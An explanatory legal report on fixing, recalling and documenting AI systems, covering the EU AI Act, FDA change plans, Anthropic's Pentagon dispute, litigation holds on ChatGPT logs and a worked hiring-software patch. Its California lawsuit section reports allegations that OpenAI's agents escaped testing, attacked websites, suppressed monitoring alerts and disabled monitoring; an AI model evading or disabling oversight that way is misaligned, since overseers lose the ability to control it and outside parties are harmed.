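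| Change to the hiring assistant | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Repairing a crash, with no effect on scores | No |
| Adjusting the instructions within limits set out in the first assessment | No, because the vendor planned it |
| Moving to a new underlying model that the assessment did not foresee | Probably, if it affects accuracy or fairness |
| Using the scores to choose staff for redundancy | Yes, because the purpose is new |
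| Switching off scoring | Very unlikely |

Read literally, the AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" covers improvements, since a repair that makes scores fairer also "affects" compliance. The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act says that a security update is not a substantial modification if it reduces risk and doesn't change the product's purpose. The AI Act has no equivalent passage, so although a regulator would probably treat such a repair the same way, a vendor can't be certain.

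The new assessment of a hiring tool need not take long because the vendor does it itself. The vendor checks its quality system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration. Many medical devices need an assessment by an independent body, which can take months, so it is much harder to fix them quickly and also reassess them.

The definition of substantial modification also affects systems exempt under the Act's grace period. These systems lose their exemption after a "significant" design change, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. A vendor with an exempt system therefore has a reason to patch around a fault instead of redesigning the part that causes it.

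General-purpose models need no conformity assessment. But California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, so a large safety retraining could require a new report.

### Planning changes in advance

A vendor can avoid a new assessment by describing likely changes in the first one. Article 43(4) expressly exempts predetermined changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, which the hiring assistant does not. But the general definition excludes planned changes for any system, so the assistant's vendor can probably rely on the definition instead.

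The plan has to be specific. An entry such as "We may improve the model" would exempt every change and give an authority no information about what might change. A better entry would allow the vendor to revise the assistant's instructions if matched pairs of CVs still receive scores within two points of each other and agreement with a panel of experienced recruiters does not fall.

The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. The maker of a cleared device must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.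 The maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020. The agency's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also give the metrics, acceptance criteria and analytical methods for testing any change it covers.

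The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device is sold, while the hiring vendor writes and approves its own. The vendor's route is faster, but people outside the company might not see a badly drafted plan until something goes wrong. Neither scheme helps much with an unforeseen fault, although a company can often predict the kind of repair it will need without knowing the fault.

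### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the hiring firm's engineers rewrite the vendor's instructions so that the assistant ignores gaps in employment, they may change its accuracy in a way the vendor never assessed. The firm would then need its own conformity assessment and technical documentation. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that version, though it would generally still have to give the firm information and technical access. If the firm only uses settings that the vendor's assessment covers, it remains a deployer.

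A different test applies to changing the general-purpose model itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million words or word fragments takes about 6 × 10^18 operations (six per parameter per fragment). If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a third of that is more than a million times as much. The vendor could therefore substantially modify its hiring assistant by fine-tuning the model without becoming a model provider.

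### Duties to correct, disable or recall

If a provider has reason to believe that its high-risk system breaches the EU AI Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

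Deployers have a simpler duty under Article 26(5). They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to consider that following the instructions may create such a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. An authority can also order corrective action, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

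A company can comply with all of these rules if it disables the feature before repairing it. Switching off a feature needs no new assessment and removes the pressure to release an untested patch. This only works if customers can do without the feature, which may be much harder for a hospital than for a recruiter.

The United States has no general duty to recall unsafe AI. Medical device makers that correct or remove a device to reduce a health risk must report it to the FDA within ten working days. Consumer protection law can also force a company to stop using a system. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters.

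### Anthropic v. Department of War

A provider can also restrict what customers do with a model. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, is about whether the government can treat such limits as a security risk.

The Department had used Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025 under terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In September 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was out of date.

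On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California. In March the judge found no legitimate basis for inferring from Anthropic's "forthright insistence on usage restrictions" that the company might become a saboteur, as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In its final ruling on 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", set aside the designation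 under the first statute, and found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, including the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, take data from it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other effects.

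Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought these facts left the Department reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

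Anthropic had told the court that it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the Department deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI "trapped in amber". That reply matters beyond this contract because the ability to retrain a model also lets a company repair it.

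The majority rejected the free-speech claim on causation. Its reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies heavily on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Department still gave it part of a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

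Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". She read it alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). In her view, the Act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She did not decide the free-speech question.

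The statute's wording leaves this a close question. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which supports the majority's reading. But the majority defines "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, which describes nearly everything a software company does to its product. Without some limit, an ordinary licence restriction can count as a national-security risk, an objection raised by the trade association CCIA.

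On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

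### What the ruling means for safety limits

The ruling does not make safety restrictions illegal or require anyone to sell AI to the military without them. Nor can an agency exclude a supplier just because it dislikes the supplier's terms. The agency's head must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority applied the last condition leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude.

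The exclusion also does not cover a supplier's other business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department, according to an April court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Contractors may still be more cautious than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

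Being open about a model's limits does not protect a federal supplier from exclusion. Everyone knew about Anthropic's two limits, and the majority still treated the company's ability to enforce them as a risk. Its reasoning could extend beyond weapons and surveillance to any built-in refusal that stops a government user from doing something lawful. The D.C. Circuit is the only court that reviews exclusions under the 2018 Act, so its reading applies to suppliers everywhere unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

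A supplier that wants to keep its limits on use should have the agency accept them in writing before the work starts. The contract could also let the agency test each new version and keep the old one until it approves the replacement. This would reduce the worry about hidden changes, but it would not settle a dispute over a use that the agency wants and the supplier refuses to allow.

### Why Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026

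Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a US export control order that restricted access by non-US nationals, rather than to customers' complaints about data retention around the same time.

On that account, the law required Anthropic to block foreign nationals but did not require it to block Americans. An executive at an identity-security company told Willing that a complete shutdown was the only way to comply, because AI companies don't really know who is using their models. Logging in with a password doesn't establish a user's nationality.

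The withdrawal shows how a legal order restricting some users' access can lead a company to withdraw a model from everyone when its software cannot block only those users. It was neither a recall under the AI Act nor a response to the retention dispute. Companies that expect such orders could verify users of their most capable models in advance, though they would have to collect and protect identity documents.

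When a customer loses access to a model, the reason hardly matters that day. If the hiring assistant had run only on Fable 5, the firm's recruiters in both Berlin and California would have lost their rankings after three days of use. The vendor needs a second model that it has already tested and included in its conformity assessment.

### Designing changes that a company can reverse

*Filters or weights.* A filter checks what enters or leaves the model. A company can add one in an hour, apply it to a single product and remove it if it causes trouble, but filters usually catch only the cases their designers thought of. Retraining changes the model's weights and can remove the tendency behind the problem, but it takes longer and may unintentionally change other behaviour. It often makes sense to use a filter while the company retrains and tests the model. The hiring vendor can adjust its own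 filters and instructions, but it usually depends on the model company to change the weights.

*Staged rollout* gives a new version to a few users first. If a patch mishandles one application in 200, a trial on 100 applications has a 39% chance of including a mishandled one (1 − 0.995^100), while a trial on 1,000 has a 99% chance. For hiring, the vendor should assign versions by vacancy. Otherwise, different versions could score two people competing for the same job, which is unfair and hard to explain to them.

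*Rollback copies* let a company return to an earlier version. Each copy has to include the instructions, settings, filters and database format as well as the model, because nobody has tested the old model with new instructions. Returning to an assessed version is easier to defend than releasing a new one. Rolling back doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, or if the model company has retired the old model.

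With *version pinning*, a customer stays on one version of a model until the customer chooses to switch. This keeps evaluation scores comparable and gives the customer time to test new versions. But the customer also keeps the old version's faults, and a provider that has promised never to change that version may be unable to meet its duty to correct them.

The contract should therefore allow emergency changes even if it pins the model version. It should define an emergency, for example as a likely breach of law or a risk of serious harm, so that the vendor can't use the clause for an ordinary upgrade. The vendor should explain the change within a day, supply its test results and restore the old version if the change makes things worse. The customer also needs the right to switch the system off without paying a penalty. The vendor needs matching terms from the model company, including several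 months' notice before it withdraws a model.

### One urgent patch

On 2 May 2028, the vendor moves the hiring assistant to a new version of its underlying model. On 10 May, a recruiter reviewing rejected applications without seeing the scores finds several good candidates, all of whom had worked part-time. Deleting "part-time" from their CVs and rerunning them raises the scores by about 15 points. More women than men work part-time in Germany, so scoring part-time workers lower may be unlawful indirect discrimination.

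The firm suspends scoring that morning, as Article 26(5) requires, and tells the vendor and the authority. Recruiters can still open applications in order of arrival. The firm's own engineers could instruct the assistant to ignore working hours, but they don't, because that change might make the firm the assistant's provider. The firm holds back about 300 rejection e-mails that are still in the one-day queue, but roughly 2,000 others have already gone out.

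By noon the vendor has used the emergency clause to restore the April version for all its customers, including those that pinned the May one. It reruns the recruiter's examples and 400 matched pairs of CVs, and the difference disappears. The firm turns scoring back on that afternoon. The vendor also checks whether the fault is a serious incident that it has to report.

The rollback is temporary because the model company will retire the April model on 1 June. The vendor therefore writes a new instruction for the May model that counts a part-time year as a year of experience. The vendor's conformity assessment already allows changes to the instructions that pass the paired-CV test and keep agreement with expert recruiters above a set minimum. The new instruction passes both tests for office jobs, but agreement falls below the minimum for warehouse jobs, where hours of machine experience matter.

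The vendor can release the patch for office jobs as a planned change. For warehouse jobs, it needs to improve the patch or complete a new assessment. If it has done neither by 1 June, it must leave scoring off for those jobs. It should also re-examine the 2 May update. The original tests did not vary working hours, so the vendor may have treated that update as a planned change even though it had never checked an effect this large.

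Correcting the software does not help the people it has already rejected, so the firm reruns the applications from those eight days. It reruns all 2,600 or so because raising the part-time applicants' scores changes everyone else's rank as well. Recruiters read the CVs of rejected applicants who move up, and the firm writes to those it wants to reconsider. If the firm has already filled the vacancy, it may be too late to reconsider an applicant, and the applicant may have a claim for compensation.

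## Safety records as evidence in court

The tests that let the hiring firm fix the part-time fault could also help a rejected applicant sue it. Her lawyer would want the recruiter's blind review, the scores with and without "part-time", and the vendor's original test plan. The scores suggest that the assistant marked her down, and the plan shows that the vendor never tested the effect of working hours. A company needs its engineers to keep such records to make its software safe, but a lawyer thinking only of the next lawsuit may prefer that they didn't.

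### The hold on ChatGPT's deleted chats

A litigation hold is the duty to stop deleting material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. In US federal courts, the duty starts when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. If the company carelessly loses electronic evidence that nobody can replace, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The company must have meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before the judge can tell jurors to assume that it was unfavourable to the company.

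The best-known legal hold on AI logs came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and other news publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversations so they could see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, explains that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this voluntarily. She therefore directed it to preserve and segregate all output data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

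In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025) writes that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

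For European users, the order conflicted with the GDPR's storage limits, and a US court order does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR. Lightcap did not directly answer whether the order violated the GDPR, but wrote that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law.

A few days later, Wang refused to reconsider. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein also refused, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because those users are infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). People also delete chats about their health or their marriage, so the inference is weak evidence about any one user. But it is a reason to keep some deleted chats, because the remaining chats may be a biased sample.

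The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that it also agreed to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. A hold this narrow might have worked from the start if OpenAI had been able to propose one in January.

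### From storing chats to handing them over

The May 2025 order only required OpenAI to store the chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million anonymised chats (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025)). The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for chats involving the publishers' work and hand over only those, but Wang rejected the offer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ordered to Turn Over Millions of ChatGPT Records* (2025), the company argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones.

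Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang had reasoned that even chats without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). She found three safeguards sufficient: reducing the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the material. The restriction on use is probably the most important, since people often identify themselves in what they type.

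In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs, all from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Adding a safeguard can therefore lead an opponent to seek records from before it existed.

The dispute is now about what OpenAI deleted. In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and kept deleting after the court's order. They also allege that it misled the court for two years about its ability to search its data. They want the judge to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false",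 according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the main question of fair use was also still undecided in early November. If the judge grants the publishers' request, the missing logs could hurt OpenAI more than their contents would have.

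### California's case against OpenAI

Safety records can also become evidence of what a company knew. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, an interference with rights that many people share. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident or requires proof that OpenAI intended its agents to hack anyone.

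Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and much of his evidence comes from the company:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, calls for continuous and robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that the company never put such monitoring in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).
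- OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.
- A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how Bonta cites both publications.
- OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

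The framework matters most for the deception claim, because a company that advertises constant monitoring and doesn't do it has misled people regardless of the risk. The research on supervision is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because it describes a problem every developer shares. But when OpenAI runs its next test, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

The gap between 80 and 27 looks bad, though different definitions or incidents still under review may explain part of it. The gap also puts a company that counts its failures at a disadvantage to one that never looks for them.

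OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving" blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

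The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, and a million of those would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models, which may matter more to the company than the penalties. No court has yet tested his allegations.

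### Demands from other authorities

The Federal Trade Commission is collecting similar records. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

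An authority can trigger a litigation hold with a letter. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had demanded that OpenAI immediately preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications about the Hugging Face incident. The letter is not a court order, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

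Warnings from staff can be as damaging as test results. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). The claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). When managers reject a warning for good reasons, their decision is much easier to defend if someone wrote those reasons down.

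### Negligence and what a company should have known

In a US negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. A company memo describing the danger makes it easy to prove that the danger was foreseeable. The memo can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a risk.

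The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a teenager burned when a Ford Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

The tests were so damaging because Ford sold the car without the cheap repairs they pointed to, so the case is not a reason to avoid testing. Ignorance is also only a partial defence, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have known. In California, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn about a risk that was knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, even if it never looked. If other hiring vendors routinely test for bias, a vendor that doesn't is easier to call careless.

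Discrimination law creates a stronger incentive to test. California's rules on automated hiring make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. Courts can consider how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. In Germany, if an applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, which is harder without records. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can help her establish such facts.

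### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

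A claimant still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

1. *Disclosure.* If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. *Presumption of a defect.* The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
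3. *Complexity.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

Manufacturers may rebut all of these presumptions, and good records are the best way to do so. The directive's preamble cites a product that cannot log its operation when the law requires it to as an example of a breached safety rule. A vendor that left logging out of a high-risk system could therefore face a presumption of defect in an injury case. Under the AI Act, this is realistic only once the logging rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

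A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so skipping the relevant test does not help a company. Some member states may restrict the defence.

A weakness of the disclosure duty is that it covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so claimants can't obtain a test report that nobody wrote. The presumption for complex products reduces the advantage of having written nothing, but the claimant must still persuade a court that a defect is likely.

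The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves, so a job applicant rejected by a vendor's hiring software would have to use discrimination law. A patient injured because of the same vendor's medical triage software could claim under the directive. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

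### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. In the United States, it covers what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). It does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw an agent leave its sandbox has to say so if asked under oath, even if she first reported it to a lawyer.

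A related US rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Companies often have a law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping the rule will cover their report. This failed for the bank Capital One after a data breach in 2019. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the investigators' report because it had already retained the same investigators for similar work and would have needed much the same report for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees.

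Under the Capital One ruling, a report is less likely to be privileged if engineers use it to repair a system, but keeping it with the lawyers does little for safety. Companies can resolve this by writing a technical report on what happened and what to fix, and a separate legal memo on liability. They should assume that an opponent will read the technical report. Publishing a report, as OpenAI did after the hack, gives up any privilege in it but lets outsiders check the company's account.

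EU privilege is narrower in that it does not cover advice from in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations, as the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). If the courts take the same view of investigations by the Commission's AI Office, a memo from a provider's own legal department might not be protected.

### Repairs made after an accident

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. Without this rule, companies might delay a fix until the lawsuit was over. If the vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions after an applicant complains, her lawyer can't use the rewrite to prove that the vendor was negligent or that the assistant was defective.

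The protection has large gaps. A court may admit evidence of a repair for another purpose, such as rebutting a vendor's claim that no repair was feasible. Courts have generally not treated the investigation that led to a repair as part of the repair, so the investigation may be admissible even when the repair isn't. The rule also doesn't cover a repair released before the injury. California has a similar rule, but its supreme court held in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

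The new EU directive has a milder equivalent. A product is not defective solely because the manufacturer later releases a better version or an update. But a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update while the software is under its control, so delaying a patch is also legally risky.

### Rules that protect candour

Some laws reward companies for looking for problems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. Usually, the attorney general must also give the company 60 days to correct a violation.

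The Texas defence is well designed because it depends on finding the fault. However, its reach is small because only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and an injured person can still sue under other laws. In 2018, Ohio went further for data breaches by giving companies a defence against certain private claims if their cybersecurity programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework. Companies may respond to any such defence by documenting a programme without following it, so the defence should require evidence that the programme operated.

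The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers less protection. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it can still be used. German data protection law protects companies more, because authorities need a company's consent to use its own breach notification in proceedings to fine it. If the hiring firm reported the leak of applicants' files, its notification would have that protection, although the authority could still find the same facts elsewhere.

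Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report safety problems. Pilots and others can send reports to a system that the US space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA will not impose a penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, it was inadvertent, and it involved neither a crime nor an accident. This promise is credible because the reports go to NASA first instead of directly to the FAA.

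US law also bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident from damages lawsuits, but allows parties to use its investigators' factual findings. This is the best model for AI because victims keep access to the facts and investigators can speculate freely about causes. Adopting it would require an independent body to investigate AI accidents, which the United States doesn't have.

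### Does documentation raise or lower liability?

Each claim is true in different circumstances. Suppose, using invented figures, that the part-time fault gives one in 100 affected applicants a good claim worth €5,000, and that 30% of those claims succeed without internal records and 90% succeed with them.

| What the firm does | Applications affected | Good claims | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
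| Finds the fault after eight days and fixes it | 2,600 | 26 | €117,000 |
| Never looks, and the fault lasts a year | 120,000 | 1,200 | €1.8 million |
| Records the fault after eight days but leaves it for a year | 120,000 | 1,200 | €5.4 million |

The worst record a firm can have is one that describes a danger and contains no response, because records triple the cost of a fault that the firm ignores. But a firm that acts on its records faces so few claims that it is far better off than one that never looked for faults.

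Not testing can cost a company less than testing when victims are unlikely to discover the harm. In this example, it does if fewer than about 2% of the good claims would succeed without records. That is quite plausible for hiring, because rejected applicants rarely learn how they were scored. Fear of lawsuits alone will not make a company test for such hidden harms, so testing, logging and inspections have to be mandatory.

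Some evidence from medicine counts against the prediction that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that monthly lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so it can't prove that candour caused the drop.

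No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers write less down because they fear litigation, but there are examples from other parts of the technology industry. In the US government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had kept employees' chats set to delete after 24 hours and trained staff to avoid certain words. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told the US Senate that company lawyers had restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this.

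Judging from these cases, some AI companies probably do the same, but the cases can't show how many. The effect would also be hard to detect, because an investigator would have to establish that employees had chosen not to write certain memos.

### What to write, what to delete and what to hold

Incident notes should record facts, times and uncertainty. A useful note from the part-time case might read: "10 May, 09:20. Deleted 'part-time' from 12 CVs. Scores rose by about 15 points. Cause unknown. Scoring suspended at 09:45." A note that "the model hates mothers" would be less accurate and look worse in court. Staff should still be free to write that they think a system is dangerous, because a rule against alarming words would suppress the warnings managers most need. Every recorded risk needs an owner, a decision with reasons, and the date someone checked the result.

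A deletion schedule protects a company only if the company was already following it before any dispute arose. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) that ordinary retention policies are common and lawful, even though part of their purpose is to keep information from others. The schedule does not protect a company that deletes records early because a complaint has arrived, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime. Automatic deletion on fixed dates is easier to defend than an employee's decision about what to erase.

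A litigation hold should be as narrow as the dispute allows. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line, and to track the volume, cost and privacy burden of what they preserve. A company with these controls can offer a judge a workable alternative to keeping everything. Maatman and colleagues also warn that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying evidence.

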